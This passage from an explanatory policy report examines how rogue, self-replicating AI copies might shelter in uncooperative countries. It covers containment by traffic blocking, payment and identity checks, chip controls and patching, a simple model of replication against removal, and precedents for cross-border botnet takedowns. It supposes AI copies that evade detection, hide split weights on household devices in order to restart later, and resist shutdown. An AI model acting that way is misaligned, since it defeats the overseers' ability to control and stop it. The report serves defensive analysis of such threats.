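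His eight recommendations deal mostly with prevention. According to the Serbian Novosti news report *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, they include stronger identity checks, payment controls, liability for those who build and release such agents, and an American-led international effort to limit the release of open-weight models. Identity checks and payment controls could make it harder for a copy to rent a GPU from an ordinary company, but they would do less in a country that didn't adopt them.

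Other writers disagree about how near this is. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues that the best current systems may already have the necessary abilities. ITWeb argues that only procurement remains, because a developer can already buy payment systems, wallets and computing power. But buying these is much easier than keeping an unattended business going for a year, and the evidence Qu and colleagues collected is about running the business. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the possible dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers have yet to establish which of these threats are realistic.

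### Why a government might refuse

The tolerance attributed to Russia depends on criminals keeping their side of the bargain, and a rogue AI would be a much worse partner.

A ransomware gang in Moscow spares Russian companies partly because its members live there and know they could be arrested. A person could instruct an AI agent to spare the same companies, but a rogue copy is by definition out of that person's control, and its successors might drop the instruction or misjudge who owns a target. A government would have to trust every later copy, including those running abroad, and could not check their behavior by watching a few suspects.

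The government would also lose its means of punishment. Russia could detain Volosovik and REvil's members when it chose to, and the threat of detention works because people fear prison and have homes, relatives and bank accounts within the state's reach. The authorities could switch off the copies on their own territory, but an AI with copies running in ten other countries would lose little. They also could not hand the AI over to another government as a concession, because those other copies would keep running.

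A rogue AI could also endanger the country sheltering it. The country's banks, power stations and ministries run on the same kinds of software as everyone else's, so an AI that breaks into computers abroad could break into those at home. A state that tolerates a criminal gang accepts harm to foreigners, but by sheltering a rogue AI it would accept a risk to itself in exchange for favours that nobody could promise. A government that believed all of this would have strong reasons to remove the copies quickly, whatever it thought of the country asking.

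### Why shelter might happen anyway

A government might not believe that it is hosting a rogue AI. The request to shut it down would probably come from a rival, which might withhold its best evidence to protect its sources. Showing that a program is running in a particular data centre is much easier than showing that nobody controls it. Participants in a crisis exercise by RAND, a US research institute, had to advise on a cyberattack before anyone could attribute it to uncontrolled AI agents. Real attacks could stay ambiguous for longer. According to AI Central, the security firm Dream reported in August 2026 that suspected Chinese-linked hackers had used agents built on free software against Taiwanese government systems. The agents chose new targets on their own, so the pattern of the attack alone could hardly have shown whether people still controlled them.

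The accused government might also know that the agents were its own. In Ånestrand's scenario, states release self-copying agents for cyberwarfare because this hides where an attack came from, and these agents make up a fifth of the first 100,000 rogue copies. That share is invented, but the motive is plausible. It would make honest denials harder to believe, because any government with a rogue copy on its territory would be suspected of launching it.

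A government might want the model for itself. A leading company's stolen weights could be far more valuable to an intelligence service than a criminal's information about foreign targets. But the government would need only a copy of the weights, and could then shut down the rogue copies and run the model under its own control. A government that wanted the weights would therefore have reason to delay, keep the matter secret and refuse to return the machines, but less reason to shelter the rogue copies for long.

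Rogue copies could keep running for longer by paying rent to data centres, and perhaps by doing useful work for local firms or bribing officials. Cambodia's scam compounds, for example, have survived repeated raids. The people who profit from such businesses often don't bear the risk to the country, so a warning that persuades a president may not persuade an official who owns part of the data centre.

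Some governments would fear a takedown requested from abroad more than the AI itself. Accepting the request might mean giving foreign investigators access to a data centre that also serves the army or the ministries, and the government might worry that agreeing once would make later requests harder to refuse. If its own technicians could find the copies, it could avoid this by removing them and saying nothing. Foreign governments would then have no way to tell whether it had done so.

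Finally, the machines may be somewhere the government does not control, such as the militia-held parts of Myanmar. Copies there would still need electricity and an internet connection, which a neighbour such as Thailand might be able to cut off.

Some of these reasons for shelter would last longer than others. Disbelief would probably end once the copies attacked a bank in the country hosting them, and anyone sheltering the copies to obtain the model would lose that reason after downloading it. Corruption and lack of control could go on for years. Deliberate long-term protection of a copy that a government knows to be uncontrolled looks unlikely, because the arguments against it are strong. Delay looks much more likely, and it might give the copies enough time to multiply. Stark's network lasted a year after the EU sanctioned it, and a population of copies that doubled every month would grow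 about 4,000-fold in that time.

### Conficker

Companies and registries from rival countries have worked together against a self-spreading program before. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and reached millions of them within months. Each day the infected machines generated 250 domain names from a formula and tried to contact them for instructions, so whoever controlled the worm needed to register only one.

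Researchers worked out the formula and began registering the names first. In February 2009 Microsoft, ICANN, security companies and several domain registries, including China's, announced a coalition that became known as the Conficker Working Group. The next version of the worm generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had to persuade registries around the world to block the names, and it won wide cooperation in a few weeks without a treaty.

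The group largely stopped the worm's controllers from using domain names. But the newer version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines, and in April 2009 some machines received an update that installed spam software and a fake antivirus program. More than a year later, millions of computers were still infected because their owners had not cleaned them, and the group had no authority over those machines.

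The request to the registries was also unusually easy to grant, because they only had to withhold random-letter domain names that hardly anyone else wanted, and the researchers could give them an exact list. Removing rogue AI copies would mean first distinguishing them from the many legitimate servers running the same models, then switching off machines, some of which would belong to paying customers. Blocking domain names might not affect the copies at all.

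A government had little to gain from Conficker either, since its code was of little value to an intelligence service and it did no paid work. The computers that stayed infected were mostly harmless without new instructions. But an AI copy that survived a clean-up could carry its own instructions and start spreading again, so a coalition that reached 90% of the machines would achieve much less than the Conficker group did.

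The worm's first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard layout and left computers that had one alone. A worm's author can therefore build in an exception like the one ransomware gangs make for Russia, and every copy will repeat the same fixed test. An AI agent that rewrites its own tools would be less predictable.

### The US–China channel

A government might be more likely to believe a warning that another government gives it privately. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The two sides were due to hold their next exchange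 by November. Public accounts describe the agreement to create the channel but no incident in which either government used it.

If American investigators found rogue copies in a Chinese data centre, they could pass on the addresses without a public accusation, and the Chinese authorities could remove the copies without appearing to give in. China has capable police and firm control of its networks, so it could act within hours if it believed the warning. The agreement does not cover Russia, Cambodia or Myanmar, where much of the shelter for cybercrime has been. Such a channel also only carries information, so a government that wanted the model or profited from the copies could ignore the warning.

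## Could copies that cannot be removed be contained from outside?

If a government shelters rogue copies, or takes a year to act against them, other countries could leave the machines running them alone and try to stop the copies from spreading or doing harm elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this containment and distinguishes it from eliminating the threat. A contained system may still be running, but it can no longer operate freely. It remains a danger because a surviving copy could operate freely again once the restrictions end.

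A copy in a haven reaches the rest of the world through its internet connection or people who act for it. Without either, it can't earn money, break into other machines or start copies abroad. Outsiders can interfere with the connection, the money and the machines it would spread to, but all these measures also affect people who have nothing to do with rogue AI.

### Refusing the haven's traffic

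Upstream providers outside the haven can stop carrying the host's traffic without help from the haven's police. This works even on a host that owns its building and GPUs, because the host still depends on other companies for international connections. One provider's refusal achieves little if another takes the business, as MIRhosting did for Stark's successor. CISA and its partners therefore suggest that internet providers agree on a common code and write it into the contracts between them. They could block all the malicious address ranges in a network for 90 days, then ask the operator or its upstream provider to confirm that the abusive customers have gone, and repeat the block if nothing has changed. An honest business with addresses in a blocked range would be unreachable from much of the world for those 90 days.

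Other networks can also use a blocklist to filter the traffic themselves. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* describes its Don't Route Or Peer list (DROP) as an advisory list for firewalls and routing equipment, so each network decides whether to use it. Oliver, Akiwate and colleagues (2022), in *Stop, DROP, and ROA*, studied 712 address ranges that joined the list between June 2019 and March 2022. After excluding 45 ranges from two unusual cases, they found that 19% had disappeared from the internet's routing tables within 30 days. The share was 71% for hijacked ranges, but ranges that a registry had properly allocated to bulletproof hosts mostly stayed. Only three of the networks they observed appeared to refuse routes because of the list. Their data would not show companies using the list in their own firewalls, so DROP probably protects more people than these figures suggest, though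 it does little to force a host offline.

The harm to innocent users depends on how much of a network is blocked at once. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that good blocklists of single addresses caused minimal damage to other websites. Blocking whole networks is far more harmful. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) measured the damage censors would cause by blocking networks to stop Snowflake, a tool that relays censored users' traffic through volunteers' computers. The damage to popular websites was over 80% for hosting networks and under 10% for home internet providers. Copies on rented GPUs would be in hosting networks, where blocking does the most damage. If copies ran on hijacked TV boxes in home networks, counting websites would understate the harm, since households would also lose access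 to whatever was on the other side of the block.

Refusing all traffic from a country's networks would also affect people in other countries. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) examined about 333,000 routes that led to popular websites through Chinese networks and found that 92% began outside China. Some of that traffic could take another route, but customers whose only provider relied on a Chinese network would be cut off. A global internet shutdown would do even more damage.

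Even a strict block would leave gaps. A copy in the haven could send its traffic through a VPN, a hijacked router or an accomplice's computer in another country, so outsiders would see only the intermediary's address. It could start a new copy of an open-weight model by renting a GPU abroad and instructing that machine to download the 119-gigabyte weights file from a public site. Only a few lines of text would have to get past the block.

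### How quickly a block must take effect

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated defences against Code-Red, a worm that had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in 2001. The first simulations assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defence. Blocking the addresses of infected machines held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only if each address reached everyone's list within 20 minutes, because after that an infected machine had usually infected another. Filtering traffic by content worked with a delay of up to two hours, because one description of the worm's traffic was enough to stop every copy.

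They then assumed that only the 100 largest networks filtered content, covering 99.7% of the routes between networks. Even an immediate reaction could not guarantee keeping infection below 18% against a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red, because the worm spread along the routes that remained open.

An AI copy would spread much more slowly than Code-Red. The copies in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and on TV boxes it would take days, so defenders might have hours or days to update a blocklist. Content filters would be less useful, because copies can encrypt their traffic and reword their messages. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering works no better than blocking addresses one by one against a worm that constantly changes its form. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect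 AI agents to vary their behaviour in this way, so that a single patch or shared signature would no longer stop all of them.

### Sanctions, payments and identity checks

Sanctions can cut a host off from its suppliers, but they apply to a named company, so a copy that moves to another host escapes them until a government sanctions that host too. The sanctioned host's honest customers also have to move, and banks that fear penalties may turn away lawful customers from the same country.

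Payment controls would target the copy itself, wherever it is hosted. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that the ability to use cryptocurrency should by itself count as a dangerous capability, because it is a step towards buying computing power and so towards self-replication. Anyone can create a Bitcoin wallet without permission, so the controls have to apply where the coins are exchanged or spent. An exchange or a company that rents out GPUs could refuse coins from a wallet that investigators had linked to a rogue copy. People who had unknowingly accepted such coins might have their own accounts frozen. Payment controls would do little against copies on hijacked machines, because those copies pay no rent.

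Identity checks make it harder to rent the machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify their customers, log what they use and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, while regulators inspect the records. The paper takes the idea from banking and cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 as proof of serious enforcement. The fine also shows that a large, closely regulated bank could fail badly at checking its customers.

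The paper's scheme is meant to stop unapproved training of the most advanced models, which takes many chips. A copy of a 27-billion-parameter model runs on one. A threshold low enough to catch it would cover every student, hobbyist and small company that rents a single GPU. These customers would have to hand over documents that the provider might leak, and some people have none that a foreign company would accept. The benefit is that investigators would have a name attached to each account. A copy could still borrow a person's identity or use a shell company, as criminals do, but it would have to find an accomplice or deceive someone. Providers that compared their records could also notice one name behind dozens of accounts.

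### Chip controls and patches

Export controls on advanced chips limit what the copies can do inside the haven, especially if they are copies of a large model. A single copy of GLM-5.2 would not fit on twelve H100s, so a country short of such chips could run very few. The controls are less useful against smaller models. A thousand copies of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about a thousand GPUs, which an uncooperative country may already have, and export controls don't stop installed chips from running. The best gaming cards may also be enough for these models already, and Air and colleagues think that even groups with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents. Extending the controls to gaming cards would affect the country's gamers, students and film studios.

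Patching protects the machines that copies would break into, but it may work less well than before, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, exploited flaws that its makers had chosen in advance, so fixing those flaws stopped it. The paper's worm, the one that ran on a hijacked A100, worked out an attack for each machine it met. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to about 20 on average. It also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with flaws made public only after its model's training ended, because it could read the published advisories.

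The test favoured the worm because every machine had at least one flaw and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In a better-defended network, each patch would still remove one way in. Machines without a GPU depended on a hijacked GPU machine to run the model, so securing the GPU machines first would cut off the others' instructions.

Patching harms innocent users less than any other measure, although it takes staff time and an update sometimes breaks the software it was meant to protect. Getting owners to patch is difficult. After Code-Red, most took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands of machines were still vulnerable six weeks later. The makers of cheap TV boxes may never issue an update.

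### A simple model

A short calculation illustrates how removal outside the haven interacts with shelter inside it. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured these rates for rogue AI copies.

Suppose that H copies run in the haven, where nobody can remove them, and x copies run everywhere else. Each copy outside makes b new copies a day, and companies and police remove copies outside at a rate of c a day, so that a copy lasts 1/c days on average. Each haven copy also places s new copies outside every day. The number of copies outside then changes at this rate:

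dx/dt = (b − c)x + sH

The first part is the growth or decline of the copies outside, and the second is the supply from the haven. If c is greater than b, the decline eventually balances the supply and x settles at sH/(c − b). If c is less than b, the copies outside multiply without limit.

The table shows the result when s is 0.1 and b is 0.5. A b of 0.5 means that each copy outside makes a new one every two days.

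| Removal rate c | Average life of a copy outside | Copies outside, if the haven holds 1,000 | Copies outside, if the haven holds 100 | Copies outside, if the haven is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 hours | 100 | 10 | Die out |
| 1.0 | 24 hours | 200 | 20 | Die out |
| 0.6 | 40 hours | 1,000 | 100 | Die out |
| 0.4 | 60 hours | Double about every week | Double about every week | Double about every week |

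Only b and c determine whether the copies outside multiply. In the bottom row, a government that broke into the haven and destroyed every copy there would not have stopped the growth if one copy had already got out. Qu and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining population of agents is the same comparison between reproduction and removal.

When removal is fast enough, the haven determines how many copies persist outside it. Removing nine-tenths of the haven's copies would cut the number outside by nine-tenths, and so would blocking nine-tenths of the new copies it places abroad. Traffic filters, identity checks and patches could therefore achieve much of what a cross-border shutdown would. Identity checks and patches would also lower b, because copies outside the haven have to rent or hijack machines too.

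Faster removal also means the authorities have fewer copies to remove each day. With 1,000 copies in the haven and c at 1.5, they would have to remove 150 a day to hold the number steady. If c were 0.6, they would have to remove 600 a day, because each copy would have had longer to reproduce.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a standard epidemic model to a worm that spreads between AI agents. Unlike the calculation above, the model has a fixed number of possible victims, so the infection levels off instead of growing indefinitely. Its formula implies that if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round of contact, the infection would level off with more than 95% of agents infected. Even if they cleaned half in each round, between 36% and 58% would be infected.

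Ordinary complaints would probably be too slow. Successful domain takedowns took about nine days on average. If removing rogue copies took as long, a copy that made one successor a week would multiply. A spreading AI would get more urgent attention than a phishing page, but only once somebody noticed it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call for decoy systems that attract malicious agents, and for an exchange where AI companies and cloud providers share warning signs. Both could raise c without a foreign government's help.

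### Where the model misleads

The rates would change over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference will replace the others. If b rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the number outside would settle at 125 instead of 100 in a country with c at 1.5, but would grow without limit in one with c at 0.6. A haven makes such a change more likely. In the example with 1,000 copies, it sends out 100 new copies a day, or 36,500 a year, and only one of them has to find a method that the defenders can't match. This is the best reason to empty a haven even when removal outside is working.

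The model also assumes that the authorities can always remove copies fast enough. Suppose c is 1.5 but they can remove no more than 300 copies a day. That would be enough for the usual 150. But if a burst of break-ins raised the number of copies outside the haven above 400, those copies would make more than 200 new ones a day and the haven would add another 100, so the total would keep growing.

Some copies may hide, so the authorities might find most within hours but miss a few for years. The average removal rate would not show this. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights across household devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news and restart the system when governments are lifting their restrictions. Nobody has shown an AI doing this, and it would need access to a great many devices. But stored weights use no GPU and produce almost no traffic, so counting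 active copies would not reveal them.

Copies can also do harm without leaving the haven. They could run frauds, sell stolen data or advise human criminals while x stayed at zero. Blocking their traffic would reduce this harm only to the extent that it stopped them from using intermediaries.

H is also fixed in the model, although copies that earned money could buy more hardware. If they came to control much of the haven's computing power, local companies and ministries might depend on them, and a government that had only been slow to act might become unable to act. Chip controls would slow the growth in the copies' hardware but not reverse it, and cutting the copies off might then require cutting off most of the country.

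Gruetzemacher proposes that governments restrict essential infrastructure only when an incident threatens roughly as much damage as the restrictions would cause. By that standard, a few hundred small copies would justify better blocklists and faster removal, but hardly disconnecting a country. He adds that indefinite restrictions would be certain to neutralise the threat, but doubts that governments would impose them unless the damage was close to existential. He thinks one state could manage a major incident spread across several countries only by getting the others to cooperate or by violating their sovereignty.

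## What have governments already done to machines in other countries?

Governments have already changed the software on computers in other countries, so a cross-border shutdown of AI copies would have precedents. In the best-known cases, police did this from a machine in their own country, without breaking into computers abroad. The hijacked computers in a botnet regularly contact a control server for instructions and follow any reply in the right format. Police who seize that server, or take over its address, can send their own instructions, such as a command to delete the malware, to infected computers in any country.

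Officers find it harder to break into a server abroad, because its owner is trying to keep strangers out.

Five police operations worked through the malware's own control system:

| Operation | Led by | Infected computers | What police sent them | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bredolab, 2010 | Netherlands | About 30 million, by a police estimate | A warning page | Dutch criminal investigation |
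| Retadup, 2019 | France | More than 850,000 | A reply that made the worm delete itself | A prosecutor's approval |
| Emotet, 2021 | Germany and partners | About 1.6 million, 45,000 of them in the US | A file that later uninstalled the malware | Criminal investigations in several countries |
| Qakbot, 2023 | United States | More than 700,000, 200,000 of them in the US | An uninstaller | US court warrants |
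| PlugX, 2024–2025 | France and the United States | 90,000–100,000 addresses a day | The malware's own delete command | Each country's decision, with court warrants in the US |

### From Bredolab to Qakbot

In October 2010 Dutch police took over 143 Bredolab servers at LeaseWeb, an ordinary hosting company. They then used the botnet to run police code on infected computers in many countries, showing the owners a warning. Dutch police had no explicit power to enter computers remotely until 2019, so the legal basis was doubtful even for the machines in the Netherlands. The botnet's operator responded by attacking LeaseWeb with about 220,000 of the infected computers, until three more control servers in France went offline. Armenian police arrested him at Yerevan airport, and an Armenian court sentenced him to four years in prison.

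Retadup was a worm whose operators used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. Most of its victims were in Latin America, but much of its control system was in France. The antivirus company Avast found that a certain reply from the server would make the worm delete itself, so the police would not have to send any new program. In July 2019, with a prosecutor's approval, the French gendarmerie installed a replacement server to send that reply. Peru had the most infections, and there is no public sign that anyone asked its government for permission.

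Criminals used Emotet to install other gangs' malware. In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly seized its servers, and German police prepared a file that the servers sent to infected computers as an ordinary update. The file cut Emotet off from the criminals and uninstalled it on 25 April. Officers outside the United States, with American cooperation, had put the file on servers in their own countries, so the FBI did not itself send it to the 45,000 American computers. Criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November.

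Qakbot also helped ransomware gangs get into companies. In August 2023 the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers, which made infected computers download an uninstaller. About half a million of the computers were outside the United States, where an American warrant has no force. Six European countries helped, but Qakbot had victims in many more. Its makers were sending out a new version by December.

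Deleting malware from a computer in another country without that country's consent is a cross-border shutdown, even if the computer's owner would welcome it. On that reading, at least the operations against Retadup and Qakbot involved a great many cross-border shutdowns.

### PlugX and consent by country

The PlugX operation was more careful about consent. According to the Justice Department, hackers paid by the Chinese government had used this version of the malware to steal information. It could spread through USB drives, and it kept spreading after its makers stopped using one of its control servers. Aimé and Meslay (2024), who worked for the French security company Sekoia, describe in *Unplugging PlugX* how they took over that server's address for $7.

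Over six months, 2.5 million different IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted the server. The number of computers was much lower, because home internet connections often change address. Only 90,000 to 100,000 addresses appeared on any one day. Aimé and Meslay wanted to clean the machines because anyone else who obtained the server's address could have taken over the botnet just as cheaply.

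Sekoia had found a command that would make the malware delete itself, and could have sent it to every infected computer that made contact. The Record reported that the researchers worried this might be illegal. They proposed "sovereign" disinfection, in which each country would decide whether to clean the computers on its own territory. According to SecurityWeek, Sekoia gave police and national computer emergency teams its data on infections and left the decision to them.

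French prosecutors opened an investigation into the PlugX malware, and the French clean-up began on 18 July 2024 (Paganini, 2024, *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*). Europol passed the method on to partner countries. A simple command removed the malware from the computer alone, while a second method would have run a new program to clean any connected USB drive as well. The campaign mostly used the simple command because it was less intrusive (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*). This left infected drives in circulation that could infect other computers.

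A court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the American part of the operation. The FBI first tested the command and confirmed that it neither affected a computer's legitimate functions nor collected the contents of files. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Schneier, in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, cites an FBI count of at least 45,000 American addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. The ratio of these two numbers is not a success rate, because addresses change and some owners had probably removed the malware themselves.

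Owners had no choice about the removal. The FBI did not warn them beforehand because the Chinese hackers might have changed the malware in response, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The FBI notified them afterwards through their internet providers. In the United States a judge authorized the removal in place of the owners, and other countries could apply their own rules.

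Although the service was free, only 34 countries asked for the records of infections on their territory, and only 22, about an eighth of the countries where infections had appeared, expressed an interest in the clean-up. More than 80% of the infections were in about 15 countries, with Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia at the top, according to Digital Watch's *Malware tied to China detected in more than 170 countries, researchers say*. If a handful of those 15 refused or did not reply, most of the infected computers could therefore stay infected.

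Getting consent also took time. Sekoia took over the address in 2023, and the last American warrant ended in January 2025. The delay did little harm because nobody was giving the malware orders. AI copies would have kept multiplying, though a government would presumably answer faster if it thought the danger was that serious.

Most cross-border police work on criminal servers also starts by telling the other country. In June 2024 American authorities told France that some servers behind SocksEscort, which sold access to hijacked routers, were on its territory. The Paris Public Prosecutor's Office (2026) opened its own investigation, and the joint raid followed in March 2026, 21 months after the tip. In Operation Endgame, a larger action against six malware families in May 2024, the Paris office worked with German, Dutch, American, British and Danish authorities. Cooper and Chertoff (2026),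 in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that American police clean-ups have usually relied on a court's authorisation, foreign partners acting within their own jurisdictions, or both.

### Breaking into machines abroad

Governments have also broken into machines in other countries. Intelligence and military agencies do much of this work and rarely admit it, so the public record is incomplete.

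In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview and recorded the passwords they typed. Agents then logged in to the men's computers in Chelyabinsk and copied the data. An American judge accepted the evidence. In 2002 the FSB opened a criminal case against one of the agents for unauthorised access. The case had no practical effect, since the United States was not going to hand him over, but it shows a state objecting to remote access by foreign police even though the agents had damaged nothing.

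The FBI went much further in 2015, when it took over Playpen, a child abuse site that visitors could reach only through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The FBI kept the site running for about two weeks and used it to send visitors' computers a program that reported their real internet addresses. With a single warrant, it reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. It could not have asked those countries first, because it did not know where the computers were until the program ran. No government seems to have complained publicly, and police in Europe used the results to arrest hundreds of suspects.

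The closest precedents for disabling a server against its owner's wishes come from US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force. Around the 2018 congressional elections, it cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran political influence campaigns. Trump confirmed this in an interview two years later. In October 2020, the Washington Post reported that Cyber Command had also disrupted Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers, partly by sending the computers a file that disconnected them from their controllers, but Trickbot's operators soon recovered. A year later, Reuters reported that a foreign partner of the United States had hacked the REvil gang's servers, and the gang's site went offline.

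These operations were brief and aimed at a few organisations. Trickbot's recovery suggests that remote shutdowns have the same weakness as seizures.

### Silence and consent

There is no public record of any state protesting against the five clean-ups, but this is weak evidence of approval. Some governments may not have known enough to object. Peru or Nigeria, for example, may never have learned which of its citizens' computers had received a command from France or the United States. Governments that did know had little reason to object to the free removal of criminal software. They may also have wanted to keep the option of doing the same later, or have complained in private.

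The PlugX case is a reason to doubt that silence was consent. When Sekoia asked, most countries did not express an interest. Some probably never saw the message or had nobody to deal with it, but the researchers treated a failure to answer as a refusal. If they had counted it as agreement, they could have cleaned every machine at once.

The FSB's case against the FBI agent also shows that a state's reaction depends on whose interests the operation affects. Russian authorities defended two suspected criminals' computers when the intruder was the United States.

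### Why victims' computers are weak precedent

Owners of computers infected with PlugX lost nothing when the malware was removed, and would almost certainly have agreed to the removal if asked. But someone who is paid to host a rogue copy, or who owns GPUs bought to run one, wants the machine to keep running. That person can restore the copy from a backup, block the route the police used and complain to the government. If the host has powerful friends, the government may take up the complaint.

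The clean-ups also depended on machines contacting a control server for instructions. An AI copy with its own weights and tools does not need to contact anyone, so there may be no server to seize. If copies coordinated through a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the police could take over the board, but the copies could ignore what they read there. Reaching independent copies would mean breaking into each machine. Cyber Command did this to a few organisations, but no police clean-up has done it at scale.

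A delete command is also harder to test for rogue AI copies. Every computer infected with this version of PlugX contained nearly the same program, so the FBI could try the command in advance and know what it would do. A rogue copy may have rewritten its own software and may share a server with other customers' files.

The clean-ups are a better precedent for copies on hijacked computers, whose owners are victims, as the owners of computers infected with PlugX were. Police could enter a badly secured TV box by the same route the copy used, unless the copy had closed it, and the haven's government would have less reason to object. But if the hijacked machine belonged to a company with its own security staff, police would have to explain why they broke in instead of contacting the company.

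### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed two acts on "active cyber defence" that allow the government to act against foreign servers. The powers take effect in stages up to 2027. The government may analyse internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders to find servers used in attacks, but it may look only at technical data such as IP addresses, not the content of messages.

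Specially appointed police officers may remotely enter such a server and neutralise it, for example by deleting the attack program, if leaving it alone could cause serious harm. If the machine is abroad, or officers have no good reason to think it is in Japan, only national police officers may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister. The prime minister can order the armed forces to join in when a foreign attack is especially organised and sophisticated. An independent commission normally has to approve each action before it happens, but in an emergency the officers may act first and report to the commission afterwards.

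Japan's law lets officers act against a foreign server without the consent of the country where it is. The Japanese government has argued that international law can excuse this when it is necessary to stop a grave danger, but other states have not had to accept or reject that argument in a real case. The law targets servers attacking Japan, so it would probably cover a rogue copy that broke into a Japanese hospital's systems while the attack continued, but it would not cover a copy that quietly rented a GPU and paid its bills.

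### The American programme for private companies

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that would let private companies carry out such operations for the US government. The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), directs the National Coordination Center, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to set up the programme. Approved American companies may secretly enter foreign computers to collect information, and may disrupt or destroy systems and data. The targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests.

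The companies need written approval before each operation, and two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review every proposal. Each company must also pass vetting and hold a government contract, and it may have to deposit a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks the contract. Companies can suggest operations using information they obtain through commercial agreements with other businesses or with public agencies. Cooper and Chertoff, who are lawyers in private practice, think this is closer to ordinary defence contracting than to older proposals to let victims "hack back".

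The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum leaves open whether someone more senior could approve one.

The programme excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or are wholly directed by one, but officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Under that rule, a gang like Conti would probably be a permitted target, despite its reported contacts in Russian intelligence. Cooper and Chertoff suspect that the rule exists to reach criminals who work as proxies for states. The rule also makes mistakes more likely. In *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, Coker (2026) reports that experts warn companies could hit state-linked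 systems and cause a confrontation between governments.

The memorandum does not require anyone to ask permission from the country where a server is located, or to tell it afterwards. The Justice Department must check operations that raise questions of international law, and the State Department is among the agencies that must coordinate so that operations do not interfere with each other. A company that goes beyond what the directors approved must stop and report it, but the examples all concern harm to Americans or to computers in the United States.

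Cooper and Chertoff add that the text does not deal with foreign computer crime laws. The American law against hacking has an exception for authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but no court has ruled on whether it covers private companies, and it would not bind a foreign prosecutor. An employee of a participating company could face the same sort of charge as the FBI agent did in 2002, and business travel might make it harder to avoid.

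It is unclear how far the programme could be used against rogue AI copies. The target has to be a "foreign group" committing cybercrime, and a set of programs that nobody controls may not count as one, particularly if an American company built the model. A bulletproof host that knowingly helped the copies attack Americans would fit the definition more easily. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* observes that nothing in the memorandum excludes using AI to carry out the operations. The article recommends testing such systems on simulated networks, limiting them to a narrower set of targets and making sure that operators can shut them down. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an AI agent that went beyond its approved limits would be acting outside government supervision, so the contractor might lose whatever legal protection the contract gave it.

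Progress since August has been slow, at least in public. The operating procedures were due on 11 October. Geller (2026) reported in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* that on 30 September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended the programme as something that would benefit all Americans. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) found in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still filling the programme's senior posts and had not settled payment or legal protection for companies. In November Trump removed Cairncross. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, temporarily took over his duties, and the White House announced a reorganisation of its cyber teams, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*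 (2026).

By late November the government had published no procedures and named no participating company, and no operation under the programme had become public. Secrecy could account for some of this, because part of the memorandum is in a classified annex and covert operations would not be announced. Foreign governments have therefore had only the announcement to react to. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* links it to China's revision of its law on mobilising civilians for national defence, which came 16 days after the memorandum. Revising a major law usually takes much longer than that, so the timing is poor evidence of a response. The programme's directors must send the White House a first report by 8 February 2027, but they do not have to publish it.

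## When would a state treat a cross-border shutdown as an attack?

The American programme for private companies forbids operations that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack. Those are the two most serious categories in international law for what one state does to another. A cross-border shutdown could fall well short of both and still be unlawful. The more serious the breach, the more the affected state may do in reply:

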